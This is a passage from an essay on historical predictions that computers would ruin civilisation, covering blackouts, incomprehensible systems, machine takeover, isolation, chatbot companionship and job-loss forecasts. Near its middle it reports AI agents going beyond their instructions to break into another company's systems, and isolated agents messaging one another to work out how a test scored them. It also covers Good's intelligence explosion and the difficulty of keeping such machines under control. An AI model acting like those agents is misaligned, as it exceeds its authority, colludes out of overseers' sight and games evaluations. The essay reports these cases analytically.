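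The 2021 Texas blackouts are the best test of the January part of the story. In severe frost, power stations and gas wells froze. Some gas producers then lost electricity, which left the power stations with even less gas. Each system made the other's failure worse, as Vacca had said would happen. The state counted 246 deaths, most from cold, and some estimates are two or three times higher. The grid controllers came within minutes of losing the whole network, and prevented this by deliberately cutting off customers. Vacca had described this method, called load shedding, as the best way to stop a crisis from escalating.

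The year 2000 problem was a fault that many programs already shared, so it did not have to spread from one system to another. They stored the year as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900, all on the same night. Organisations spent between $300 billion and $600 billion worldwide on repairs, by one common estimate, and very little failed. Sceptics point out that Italy and some other countries prepared late and did hardly any worse, so part of the money was probably wasted. Others answer that those countries used software that somebody else had already repaired. Both are probably partly true. The date was also known decades ahead, which made this shared fault unusually easy to prepare for.

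On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update. Computers that loaded it crashed without warning, then crashed again on restarting. Airlines, hospitals and banks stopped work on the same morning because they used the same product, not because they had infected one another. If two systems rely on one component that fails once in 2,000 days, they will fail together once in 2,000 days, however carefully engineers keep them apart. The Swedish committee's hope that spreading out the machines would help doesn't apply here, because these machines were already spread all over the world and ran the same software.

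On 28 April 2025 Spain and Portugal lost electricity, trains and traffic lights within seconds, and much of their telephone service over the next few hours as the batteries at mobile masts ran down. Vacca had feared such a combination. The streets stayed calm, and few people are known to have died, some of them from household generator fumes. It was a mild spring day, and nearly everyone had power again by the next morning. New York had a smaller breakdown on 29 August 2021, when a brief power failure led to what officials called a "sequence of failures". It disrupted half of the subway, according to Naked Capitalism's *The Fragility of the New York City Subway System* (2021), but trains were running again the next morning.

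The Berlin blackout of January 2026, caused by arson, was much smaller than these, but it lasted four days in freezing weather. Residents could go to relatives or emergency shelters in districts that still had light and heat. Outside help also mattered in the larger blackouts. For example, French and Moroccan power lines helped restart the Spanish grid. In Vacca's scenario, New York gets almost no outside help for two weeks, and no blackout on this list has left a whole region with so little help for so long.

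## Loss of human control and understanding, 1976 to 1980

Vacca worried about systems that stop working. A system may also keep running after people have forgotten why it works as it does, and the Swedish committee had found programs in daily use that only the people who wrote them understood. In the late 1970s this led to two fears. One was that people would hand decisions to programs nobody understands, and the other was that intelligent machines would take power. Neither implies the other, since a tax program can baffle everyone who works with it without being intelligent, and a very intelligent machine might explain its decisions clearly and still be dangerous.

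### ELIZA, and what computers ought not to do

Joseph Weizenbaum, who had lost the chess bet to Vacca, taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) grew out of ELIZA, a program he had published ten years earlier that could imitate a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in what the user typed and rearranged the user's words by fixed rules. If a user complained about their mother, for example, it might respond with a request to hear more about the family. When it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase. But Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, began typing to it and soon asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists thought such programs could treat patients in understaffed hospitals. According to *The Limits of Computation*, many people now consider ELIZA the precursor of generative AI.

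Weizenbaum concluded that people credit a program with understanding on very little evidence, and will then give it decisions it should not make. He thought people should not let a machine give a judge's verdicts or a therapist's answers, even if it one day could, because good judgement in such matters draws on the experience of living a human life, which the machine lacks. He wanted to rule out computers for any work that calls for respect, understanding or love, and to be very wary of any use with irreversible side effects that nobody can fully foresee.

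His most dramatic example was the secret American bombing of Cambodia. The Pentagon's computers turned genuine reports of air strikes into false ones, which high officials read and believed. Admiral Thomas Moorer, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, regretted that Americans had become "slaves to these damned computers". The example fits the argument badly because nobody had lost control of the machines. Officers had arranged the falsification, so somebody knew exactly what the computers were doing. The example is relevant to the question of trust, since computer output made a lie more convincing.

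Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel prize-winning geneticist who had helped create a well-known program for chemists, sent a review to the *New York Times* in March 1976. Lederberg (1976) called the book a mosaic of "well-reasoned analysis and passionate pleading". Elsewhere he said that computers should not do what people should not do, and that the only other concern was keeping the machines under control. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", was much harsher. He argued that it would be moral to use a program as a psychotherapist if it cured people.

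Some evidence now supports McCarthy's reply. In a trial published in 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College gave about half of 210 adults a therapy chatbot for four weeks, and their symptoms improved more than those of people on a waiting list. But staff monitored the conversations for signs of danger, and the researchers compared the chatbot with no treatment, so the trial does not show whether a program should replace a therapist a patient could otherwise see. It also does not answer Weizenbaum's moral objection, which did not depend on whether the treatment worked.

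### Rosenberg's definition

Ronni Rosenberg was one of Weizenbaum's students, and IBM helped to fund her master's thesis, which she finished nine months before Parslow's paper. In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, Rosenberg (1980) tried to turn the common complaint that computer systems were hard to understand into a usable idea. She argued that whether people can understand a system depends on the context in which they use it and the criteria by which they judge it, not just on the system itself. An airline's reservation system, for example, may be perfectly clear to the clerks who use it every day but baffling to the analysts who have to modify it.

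Rosenberg used "computer system" to mean the machines and programs together with the people who choose, design, maintain and use them. Butler Lampson, a researcher at Xerox, had told an MIT audience that the text of the program completely defined the system. Rosenberg thought this definition was far too narrow. She called a system "functionally incomprehensible" if people cannot understand it in relation to the problem they believe it is solving.

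A very large program may still be comprehensible on this definition. MACSYMA, which solved problems in integral calculus, was enormous, and few of its users knew anything about its code. They didn't need to, because they could check its answers against the calculus. She said much the same of DENDRAL, a program for chemists that Lederberg had helped create and that rested on a sound theory of mass spectrometry.

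Rosenberg contrasted these with the computer system that the Bank of America built in the late 1960s. Its designers discovered that the bank had no complete set of rules for banking. Staff had settled unusual cases one at a time, with some leniency for clients they knew. The program needed rules, so the bank had to make them, which left its staff less room for personal decisions. There is no equivalent of the integral calculus for deciding whether a client deserves leniency, so it is much harder to tell when such a system has made a mistake.

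Her definition also makes the complaint harder to state, because almost every system is incomprehensible to somebody, so a critic has to say to whom and for what purpose. She had little evidence of how common the problem was. She wrote that Robert Johnson, a vice-president of the computer maker Burroughs, considered it the most serious problem facing the industry, but her footnote for this reads "Hearsay." She also talked to computer scientists, most of whom smiled and named a favourite example, often an operating system.

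### How programs get that way

Rosenberg named three main sources of incomprehensibility: the way people write programs, their complexity, and the fact that they never stop changing.

Managers set short deadlines and rewarded programmers for getting a system to run, so they skimped on testing and documentation. Many had moved to other projects by the time the faults appeared. The sociologist Philip Kraft, whose work she used, had described how firms divided programming into small routine tasks, so that the people who wrote the pieces did not know how they fitted together. Programmers also had no profession that could set standards and expel those who ignored them. The ACM had guidelines on conduct, but it mainly served academics and other researchers, a small part of the people working with computers.

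Rosenberg's treatment of complexity is less convincing. Defenders of computers said that modern society was too complicated to manage without them. She replied that computers often created the complexity. She quoted Edwin Paxson, who wrote that as computing power increased, so did the complexity of the military analyses it fostered. John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth, had praised the college's computerised accounts but admitted that they held so much information that people could no longer cope without the computer. She concluded that the defence was "hardly tenable". This doesn't follow, because people may still need computers to deal with the complexity, even if computers may have created much of it. Her better point was that many business systems were merely big. A databank with a million similar records is not complex in the way that a model of a city is.

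The argument from continual change is the strongest. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research at MIT, had described how programmers who keep adding fixes they only partly understand lose track of the details, can no longer predict the results, and begin to watch the program as though it were a person whose behaviour is uncertain. Minsky expected this to get worse once several programmers were changing the same program, each testing it on his own examples. The common claim that a computer does only what its programmer told it to do would then no longer apply, because the program would have no single programmer.

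More testing cannot solve this because there are too many combinations of features to test. A program with twenty optional features, each either on or off, has 1,048,576 combinations. Testing them all at one a minute, without a break, would take about two years, and a twenty-first feature would double the time. In practice testers try a small sample, and they can draw conclusions about the untested combinations only if they know how the features affect one another.

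### From ignorance to trust

Rosenberg's central claim was that incomprehensible systems force people to trust them. A firm buys a computer because its competitors have one, and soon cannot work without it. Its staff then need the computer's results but can't check them. Kemeny had pointed out that it was impractical for a salaried man to take a week doing by hand what a computer does in five minutes. If the system rests on a well-understood theory, the staff can at least see whether a result agrees with that theory. Without one, they must redo the whole job or believe the machine, and Rosenberg described this as passing from reliance to "unjustified trust".

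She argued that nobody feels responsible for a large system's output because the system has no identifiable authors. She quoted Weizenbaum's 1972 conclusion that responsibility had "altogether evaporated", so that people had no basis for challenging "what the machine says". She thought trust between people was different because they share experiences that help them understand what others mean.

One objection is that people sensibly trust many things they do not understand. Most passengers can't explain how an aircraft stays up, and patients took aspirin for seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, but both had good records. Rosenberg's account of continual change partly answers this, since last year's record may belong to what is effectively a different program. A record also doesn't help with decisions that people make rarely or cannot reverse. She mentioned military command systems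 as a case in which unjustified dependence was too dangerous. But for an ordinary payroll system, a long record of correct payments is a good reason for trust.

Something very close to what she feared later happened at the British Post Office. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, largely because an accounting system called Horizon reported money missing from their branches. English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, which the accused had no way to get. In 2024 Parliament overturned hundreds of the convictions.

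Some people did understand Horizon. Engineers at Fujitsu, the company that ran it, knew about many of its faults, yet the Post Office went on telling courts that it was reliable. The people who suffered from the system could not understand it, and some of those who could have explained it kept quiet. This fits Rosenberg's definition, in which understanding depends on who is using a system and why, better than the popular idea of a machine beyond everyone's understanding. The affair ruined many lives but did not threaten the British state. Computers could destroy a civilisation this way only if similar failures happened in many institutions at once and nobody could correct them.

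### Program verification

In the 1970s some computer scientists hoped to make programs trustworthy through verification, mathematically proving that a program does what its specification requires. Rosenberg judged that verification, like structured programming and other new methods, mostly dealt with incomprehensible programs and left the larger system unchanged. Putting a finished program in order does not correct disordered thinking behind it. She did not regard incomprehensibility as fundamentally an engineering problem, and she wanted people to ask first whether a computer was suitable at all.

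Others doubted that verification would work even for programs. In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues have read the proof, used it and found the mistakes, but that nobody would read the long, tedious proof of a real program. They underestimated how well computers could check such proofs. In 2009 researchers in Sydney finished a proof for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, and a computer checked every step.

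Rosenberg's own objection has held up well. When a Lufthansa Airbus landed at Warsaw in a storm in September 1993, its software delayed some of the braking for about nine seconds because the wheels had not yet met the conditions meant to show that the aircraft was on the ground. The aircraft ran off the end of the wet runway and two people died. The software had done what its specification required, so even a perfect proof that it met the specification would not have prevented the accident.

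### George and the databank

Frank George, professor of cybernetics at Brunel, Parslow's university, feared that machines would be too capable. In the preface to *Machine takeover* (George, 1977), he complained that people who worried about physical pollution had missed the far greater danger of "information pollution". He thought the threat came from human greed for power and wealth combined with rapid progress in information processing.

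Peter Will, who worked at an IBM research centre in New York State, reviewed the book for *American Scientist* in 1978. According to Will (1978), the first half of George's argument concerned large databanks, their poor security, and the blackmail that they made possible. A dishonest clerk with paper files can betray only the few people whose files he happens to read, but someone who gets into a large databank can search it for everyone with a certain illness, debt or conviction, and choose the victims most likely to pay. In 1959 Wood had imagined officials misusing such records, and Parslow also worried about state control, but a blackmailer needs only a large, poorly secured databank, not a government job or an intelligent machine.

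George was right about the crime. In 2020 a criminal who had stolen the records of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, wrote to thousands of its patients and threatened to publish what they had told their therapists unless they paid. A Finnish court convicted a man for it in 2024. But Finland remained a stable democracy, and the growth of databanks since 1977 has not generally turned democracies into dictatorships. East Germany watched its citizens mainly with paper records, and its secret police files filled more than 100 kilometres of shelves. Databanks make surveillance cheaper for a government that already wants it, which is a serious danger, but George needed a further argument to show that they lead to totalitarianism.

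### The ultraintelligent machine

According to Will, George also argued that all the components of artificially intelligent systems already existed in principle and only needed integration, and that if such systems took over the world the result would be totalitarianism. The greed George describes in his preface is that of people, who might use intelligent machines to rule others, whereas the title suggests that the machines themselves would rule. Greedy officials are a familiar problem, but anyone claiming that machines would rule would have to show how a machine could get beyond its owners' control.

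I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War, had set out much of this in a 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of these activities, so the machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

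The definition does not guarantee an explosion, because Good's argument depends on how quickly the gains shrink, which nobody could know in 1965. If each machine designs a successor that is 50 per cent better, by whatever measure, the tenth successor is about 58 times as good as the first machine. But if the gains halve each time, from 50 per cent to 25, then 12.5 and so on, no successor is ever even two and a half times as good as the first machine. Good's remark about docility is also a condition that somebody has to meet, and he did not explain how.

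Good was much more cheerful than George. In an earlier sketch, Good (1962) wanted a single such machine, under United Nations control. If the Americans and the Russians each built one, he supposed that the two would decide to join together, which he saw as a possible route to world government. His guess for the date was 1978.

George was badly wrong about the components. The methods behind today's language models came later, and so did the machines to run them. The Cray-1, the fastest computer of 1977, could do about 160 million operations a second. Training one of the largest models of 2025 required roughly 10^26 operations, which would have taken a Cray-1 some 20 billion years. George's mistake was about the date, and it leaves open what would happen once somebody built such a machine.

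### The replies to George

Will thought the book well worth reading, but complained of its "consistent and deep pessimism". On artificial intelligence, he wrote, George "wanders off base". He gave no argument for this and referred readers to recent books by Hubert Dreyfus, Weizenbaum and Margaret Boden, who disagreed with one another. Dreyfus, an American philosopher, denied that programs following explicit rules could match human skill. Weizenbaum objected to many uses of artificial intelligence whether or not it worked. Boden, a British philosopher, largely supported the research. Of the three, only Dreyfus gave a reason to think a takeover could not happen. His doubts about explicit rules have held up well, but programs that learn from examples now do many things he thought computers could not do.

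Many people who disliked computers did not fear a takeover. Stevens, who warned in 1979 that computers would isolate people, dismissed the idea of a robot revolt.

Will's more original objection was that George had not mentioned the microprocessor. He expected the home computer to change society far more than the databank would and, if people used it properly, to bring about "full, participative democracy". He was right that home computers would spread, but he did not foresee that they and telephones would feed the databanks by sending large companies records of what their owners do, much of the time. The democratic gains have been modest. In Estonia, about half of voters in the 2023 parliamentary election voted online, which makes an ordinary election more convenient. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, counted 2024 as the nineteenth consecutive year of declining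 freedom worldwide. Computers may have had little to do with that decline, but it is hard to reconcile with the future Will hoped for.

Pamela McCorduck, an American writer who knew many of the early researchers in artificial intelligence, made the most enthusiastic case for computers. *The Universal Machine* (McCorduck, 1985) called the computer a heartening instrument because it "liberates and magnifies" people's own intelligence. Two years earlier, she and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum had published *The Fifth Generation*, which urged Americans to match a Japanese programme to build intelligent computers. Weizenbaum attacked that book in The New York Review of Books, quoting its complaint that American intellectuals "live in a dream world". The Japanese programme ended in the early 1990s, well short of its aims.

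McCorduck's general argument doesn't depend on the Japanese, but it doesn't refute George either. He had written in his preface that technology greatly amplifies both the best and the worst features of society. A machine that magnifies intelligence would do so for blackmailers as well as doctors. McCorduck expected the good uses to prevail because she believed that intelligence had always served people best. She may be right, but the power to magnify intelligence doesn't determine which uses will prevail.

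Boden's reply is the most useful of the three because she took the dangers seriously. She presented *Social implications of intelligent machines* (Boden, 1978) at the ACM's annual conference two years before Parslow spoke there. A British engineering journal had first printed the paper in 1977. Boden accepted that artificial intelligence raised the same worries as ordinary computing about privacy, unemployment, centralised power and military misuse, but she concentrated on the effects specific to intelligent machines, including a threat to people's idea of themselves. She also looked for precautions that programmers could take when writing programs and presenting them to the public.

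Boden (2007) later warned in *Artificial Intelligence* that the public could easily credit a program that seemed to have common sense with far more reasoning power than it had. Weizenbaum had the same worry about ELIZA, but Boden did not adopt his prohibition. She thought that artificial intelligence could even increase respect for the human mind by revealing how complicated it is, as long as people kept responsibility for decisions. However, precautions in how programs are presented seem to be weak. Since its release in 2022, ChatGPT has carried a notice that it may be wrong. The next year, a judge in New York fined two lawyers who had filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented, and judges have since caught hundreds of lawyers and litigants doing the same.

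In the British Academy's *Thinking intelligently about artificial intelligence*, Boden also addressed the fear of a takeover, saying that machines would not turn on people because "they don't want anything", but that they might solve a problem in ways "which don't suit us".

By 2026 companies were giving programs called agents long tasks to do on their own, and Boden's qualification had become more important than her reassurance. In July, during a test of their computer security skills, a large group of OpenAI's agents went outside their instructions and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI took about a week to trace the intrusion to them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that agents which were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages and worked together, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scoring them. This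 is poor evidence for George, since agents looking for a better score are not seeking to govern anyone. It fits much better with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1964 warning, quoted by Rosenberg, that a goal-seeking machine "will not necessarily seek our goals" unless people design it to. It also makes the docility that Good took as a condition look like the hard part of the problem. Some of the argument is now about speed, as the title of the July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier" suggests, because people need time to learn to control one generation of agents before they build the next.

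## Isolation of people from one another, 1979

In *The Role of the Microcomputer in the Demise of Western Civilization*, David Stevens (1979) predicted that small computers would end Western civilisation by letting people live without ever meeting one another. He thought cheap machines would be enough, whereas a takeover would require a very capable one. Stevens worked at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, a government research centre in California, and planned to submit the paper to an international computing congress in October 1980.

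He joked often, writing that if people defeated a robot revolt, somebody would found a Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Robots. He also told a "possibly apocryphal" story about a computer pioneer who kept a teletype in his bedroom. He and his wife had no children for years, but they had a baby within a year after the teletype was moved to the next room.

The worry was serious, because Stevens (1985) returned to it without the jokes in *A Look at White-Collar Personal Computing*. He described how an office worker with a good computer no longer needed the typists, draughtsmen and illustrators who used to handle his reports. The worker would deal with fewer people, and as the machines became more pleasant to use he would spend more time "communing with the system". John Naisbitt had predicted in his best-seller *Megatrends* that high technology would make people seek more human contact.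 Stevens answered "Perhaps" and hoped that Naisbitt was right. By then he no longer mentioned the end of civilisation, so his claim in 1979 to have "no doubt whatsoever" about it was probably partly for show.

### What would end, and what would not end it

Stevens pictured Western civilisation as a tapestry thousands of years old. Some of its threads come and go, but others have never broken, and he believed that the West could not have come into being without certain of these. If one of them broke, he thought, the whole fabric would tear beyond repair, and this was what he meant by a demise. He distinguished it from the changes brought by the steam engine, which moved people from the fields to the cities, and the car, which moved them on to the suburbs. Each of those destroyed the civilisation of its day only "in a trivial sense". He very much doubted that a demise would be the end of humanity,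 or even of civilisation. He expected another civilisation to follow, probably a worse one.

By this definition, a civilisation can end without anyone dying, so Stevens's warning is very different from Vacca's. But Stevens did not explain how to tell an essential thread from one that is merely old.

He then dismissed four other futures that people feared from the microcomputer. The first was total unemployment. Every labour-saving device had raised that fear, he argued, and each time more work had followed. The spinning jenny did the work of a thousand women, but the mills eventually needed hundreds of thousands. He expected people to use new tools to attempt harder tasks, such as controlling the weather or settling the moon. Microcomputers would also bring disabled people into work, with artificial voices for those who could not speak and workstations for the blind, both of which now exist.

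A robot revolt would first need an artificial brain of roughly human size that worked without extreme cooling. Even then, he thought, the West would survive whichever side won. If people won, they would keep the robots, since nobody gives up a convenience just because it is disobedient. If the robots won, they would swap places with their masters and keep the existing civilisation, which had included slavery since ancient Greece. He set aside the possibility that the robots would exterminate humanity, which many people who worry about such machines now fear most.

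Stevens opposed genetic engineering on moral grounds but expected it soon, along with "some great disasters". He thought its effects would be smaller than television's and would come slowly, and that the West adapted well to slow change. The last of the four was the "Ultimate Terminal Man", a person whose computer-controlled implants give him more than human abilities and less than human will. Stevens wrote that drugs and hypnosis had served the same purpose for centuries. He classed such a man as a robot made of perishable material with high maintenance costs, so he thought the arguments about robots also applied to the Terminal Man.

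These dismissals all argue that the West will survive because it has survived something similar before. He never applied that argument to his own forecast, although the West had also survived people living as hermits, using the telephone and watching several decades of television.

### Why people would stop meeting

Stevens held that people remain human only through face-to-face communication, and that anything placed between them distorts the message. He gave the example of drivers who are courteous in person and to their own passengers, but become aggressive towards everyone outside the car. He also described a computer conference for colleagues whose offices were in the same or adjoining buildings. After a misunderstanding about something one of them had said aloud, an edict made information valid only if it appeared in the conference, and the participants were soon trading insults.

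He continued that the microcomputer would bring total isolation "within the reach of anyone who wants it". People could order clothes and have them fitted remotely, and machines would monitor their health. They would not even have to go out for psychoanalysis, since some psychiatrists wanted to develop ELIZA to provide it, which horrified Weizenbaum. He thought people could practise essentially every profession except "the world's oldest" alone.

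People would choose to live like this because it was efficient, other people were doing it and, above all, it was safe. Meeting people led to involvement, and involvement was certain to bring pain. As meetings became rare, people would forget how to conduct them, the pain would grow sharper, and they would withdraw for longer.

Stevens's argument depends most on his claim about what people would choose. Much of his technical forecast has come true, but it covers only what people can do. They would lose practice with one another only after they had begun to avoid contact, and if a few withdrew while the rest went on meeting, nothing would happen to the civilisation. Yet Stevens supported the claim about choice with an uneven comparison, treating the pain of contact as certain and its joys as only possible. He left out the pain of being alone, although a few lines later he quoted a newspaper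 columnist on the "new loneliness" of television viewers.

James Martin, by contrast, promised in a 1981 book that computers would let people escape long commutes and have the leisure for "interesting pursuits outside our work". The political theorist Langdon Winner quoted the book as an example of the standard view. The sociologist Craig Calhoun (1981) argued in *The microcomputer revolution?* that social factors would largely determine how the technology developed. This is a fair objection to both Martin and Stevens, who inferred what people would do with a home computer from what it allowed them to do.

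The pandemic came close to testing Stevens's warning in the spring of 2020. Governments closed offices, shops and schools, and millions of people worked, bought food and saw doctors through a screen. Nurses, warehouse workers and delivery drivers still had to go out, so Stevens was wrong about the professions. Most people probably did not prefer isolation, since they went back to restaurants, weddings and classrooms when the restrictions ended, though many kept working from home part of the week.

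A slower trend fits his forecast better. In American time-use surveys, the average time people spent with friends in person fell from about an hour a day in 2003 to 20 minutes in 2020. The pandemic explains part of this, but the decline began long before it. The surveys do not show why it happened, and computers are only one possible cause.

### The HomeNet families

In 1995 and 1996 Robert Kraut and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University gave 93 Pittsburgh families a computer and an internet connection. Software recorded how much each person used the internet, and the researchers surveyed the families before they went online and again later. *Internet paradox* (1998) covers 169 people in 73 of the households during their first one to two years online. Heavier users talked less with their families, had fewer social contacts than before, and became lonelier and more depressed. Kraut's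 group called this a paradox because people had used the internet mostly to communicate.

The result became famous. The *New York Times* announced a "sad, lonely world", according to *The Social Impact of Internet Use*. Even *In Defense of the Internet* treated the study as the only one that had demonstrated causality. This gave the study too much credit. The researchers allowed for how lonely people had been at the start, but every family had internet access, so they could only compare heavy users with light ones. A teenager who loses his friends when he changes schools may become lonelier and spend more time online, without either causing the other.

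Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues followed 208 members of the original families until February 1998 for *Internet Evolution and Social Impact*. Of the earlier harms, only stress was still linked to internet use. Depressive symptoms had risen with use in the first period but fell with it in the second, and loneliness was no longer linked to use. Few of these people's friends and relatives had been online in 1995, but many more were by 1998. The researchers could not tell whether the internet had changed or the families had learned to use it better. Kraut seemed to favour the first explanation when he told Carnegie Mellon News (2001) that the internet was "a better place to be" than in 1995.

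They also tried to run a true experiment, offering free internet service to a random half of a group of computer buyers and giving the other half $225. Within six months 84 per cent of those given money had bought internet access, so the two halves hardly differed. The researchers merged them, added some people who had recently bought a television, and followed the whole sample of 446 for a year. People who used the internet more came to have slightly larger social circles and more face-to-face contact with friends and family. The only home activity that declined overall was watching television, which Stevens had considered one of the most isolating inventions.

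These were averages. Among people who used the internet more, extraverts became less lonely and introverts became lonelier. *Internet Paradox Revisited*, the published version, calls this pattern "rich get richer". This pattern is the best support for Stevens in the HomeNet work, because introverts are probably the most inclined to avoid meetings. But another study, of adults on low incomes, found no effect on social life or well-being.

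### Company from a machine

The HomeNet families were mostly writing to other people. Stevens imagined the computer itself as an analyst, or as a companion at chess and poker, with no other person involved. Chatbots have now made that kind of company common.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran the largest early experiment, a joint project of OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal subjects or subjects of their own choosing. By the end, people were on average very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. There was no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays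 could explain both changes. Those who talked to it longest each day ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. But they had chosen how long to talk, so loneliness may have led them to use it more.

Later experiments included a comparison group without a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano assigned people either to chat daily with Replika, a companion program, or to play word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the 183 participants showed no overall difference in loneliness or in their human relationships after 21 days. A month later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

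UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment with 296 new university students in Canada. For two weeks, each texted a randomly chosen fellow student, talked to a chatbot designed as an ideal supportive friend, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, by around nine per cent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. This counts against Stevens's view that every intermediary dehumanised people, since these students benefited from contact with a stranger through a phone screen. The benefit seems to depend on having a person at the other end.

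*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), however, reports that talking to a companion program relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. Its experiments measured relief within a day or a week, and novelty may explain part of it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found that novelty fades. In its main trial, about 2,000 British adults talked every weekday for four weeks to versions of a chatbot that ranged from cold to very friendly. At first people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had fallen to 4. They also grew sadder each week when the conversations ended, most of all with the friendly versions. They gained no discernible psychological or social benefit. This is roughly what Stevens meant by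 calling computers seductive, since people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

The only evidence over longer periods comes from surveys. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over a year. People who felt less connected to others later turned to chatbots more, and people who turned to chatbots more later reported feeling lonelier. Together, these results would form a vicious circle like the one Stevens described, but the second appeared only on a single question about isolation, not on a broader measure. Folk and Dunn warned against drawing strong conclusions.

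In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), including Kraut, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users at the start tended to use chatbots more for company a year later, even if they had not come for company. Those most involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with people in person, and this largely accounted for their lower well-being. But the researchers asked about time with people only in the second survey, so they could not establish which came first. About a quarter of those who answered again had given up chatbots altogether, so people can evidently leave the circle.

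### From lonely people to a civilisation

Studies like these can show whether a program makes its users lonelier, and which users it affects. So far the risk looks real but modest, and greatest for people who already have little company. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among users with few social contacts who sought emotional support from AI companions.

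Stevens's conclusion that face-to-face contact is essential to a civilisation can't be tested by comparison, because there are no civilisations without it. He also didn't say how much contact a civilisation needs or when the West would fail for lack of it. Western countries still function in late 2026 and their people still meet, but he could always have answered that the failure was yet to come.

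Experiments on individuals may fail to detect part of the harm. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that when people spend their evenings with a chatbot, their friends lose company too. Suppose that a share *q* of the population, scattered at random among groups of friends, stops meeting anyone. A friendship survives in person only if both friends still meet people, so the share that survives is (1 − *q*)². If half the population withdrew, three quarters of friendships would no longer involve meeting in person. A trial comparing people with and without a chatbot would not detect the loss to those who had not withdrawn, because the friends of both groups would have withdrawn at the same rate.

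The same arithmetic shows how many people would have to withdraw for Stevens's warning to come true. In Kirk and colleagues' British sample, 33 per cent had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, but only 4 per cent did so daily. Even if all the daily users stopped seeing people, and there is no sign that they have, 92 per cent of pairs of friends would still meet.

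## Mass unemployment and the collapse of order, 1978 to 1984

The fear that computers would take everyone's job was already national news in Britain when Stevens dismissed it. On 31 March 1978 the BBC's science programme *Horizon* broadcast "Now the Chips Are Down", about the jobs that microprocessors might destroy. The prime minister, James Callaghan, later mentioned it as one of the things that had made the country take notice.

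Levitan and Johnson (1982) pointed out in *The future of work* that the microprocessor made automated machinery cheaper and easier to adapt to new tasks. The microprocessor came at a bad time for Britain, where unemployment had more than doubled in seven years, to nearly 1.5 million.

### The forecasts and how people made them

Harman's pamphlet for the Socialist Workers Party, *Is a Machine After Your Job?*, collected some of the most alarming estimates from the newspapers. In a confidential report for the government, Iann Barron, a founder of the British chip maker INMOS, and Ray Curnow of the Science Policy Research Unit said unemployment would probably reach 10 to 15 per cent of the workforce, "roughly the peak of the 1930s depression". In a workforce of about 25 million, that meant 2.5 to 3.75 million people. A spokesman for the television programme *TV Eye* told the *Guardian* that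 everyone its staff had talked to thought three to four million unemployed was a definite possibility.

Researchers at the white-collar union ASTMS forecast higher unemployment, with 3.8 million out of work by 1985 and 5.2 million by 1991, although one newspaper gave the date for five million as the mid-1990s.

Some of the alarm came from lists of what the new machines could do. One unpublished report named 29 occupations at risk, among them proofreaders, draughtsmen, filing clerks and warehousemen. Harman claimed that a word processor could displace two typists out of three. Such lists can show which jobs are exposed, but they leave out how fast firms will buy the machines, what the machines will cost to run, and whether cheaper typing will increase demand for it. Estimates of how many workers a machine could replace could also be badly wrong. ASTMS claimed that one chip could replace 800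 white-collar workers. A writer in INMC 80 News, a newsletter for computer hobbyists, answered that an office machine with a chip roughly doubled one worker's output, and so replaced one worker rather than hundreds.

The most respectable forecast of five million unemployed came from a team of university economists, who blamed trade rather than computer chips. The Cambridge Economic Policy Group's *Policy Review* of 1978 estimated that unemployment would be "rising towards 5 million" ten years later. British imports of finished manufactures had risen two and a half times in seven years while factory output had barely grown, and governments held back the whole economy to keep the import bill down. The group wanted import controls and at least 50 per cent more investment in manufacturing. Its chapter on policy does not mention computers.

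The Marxist economist Andrew Glyn thought the group's computer model unnecessary. In *Cambridge Economists Predict*, Glyn (1978) wrote that anyone could get the same figure by assuming that unemployment would keep rising by nearly 250,000 a year. That assumption actually gives about 4.5 million in 1990 and reaches five million only in 1992. But his point was fair, since a model adds little evidence if its forecast matches a straight-line extension of the recent trend.

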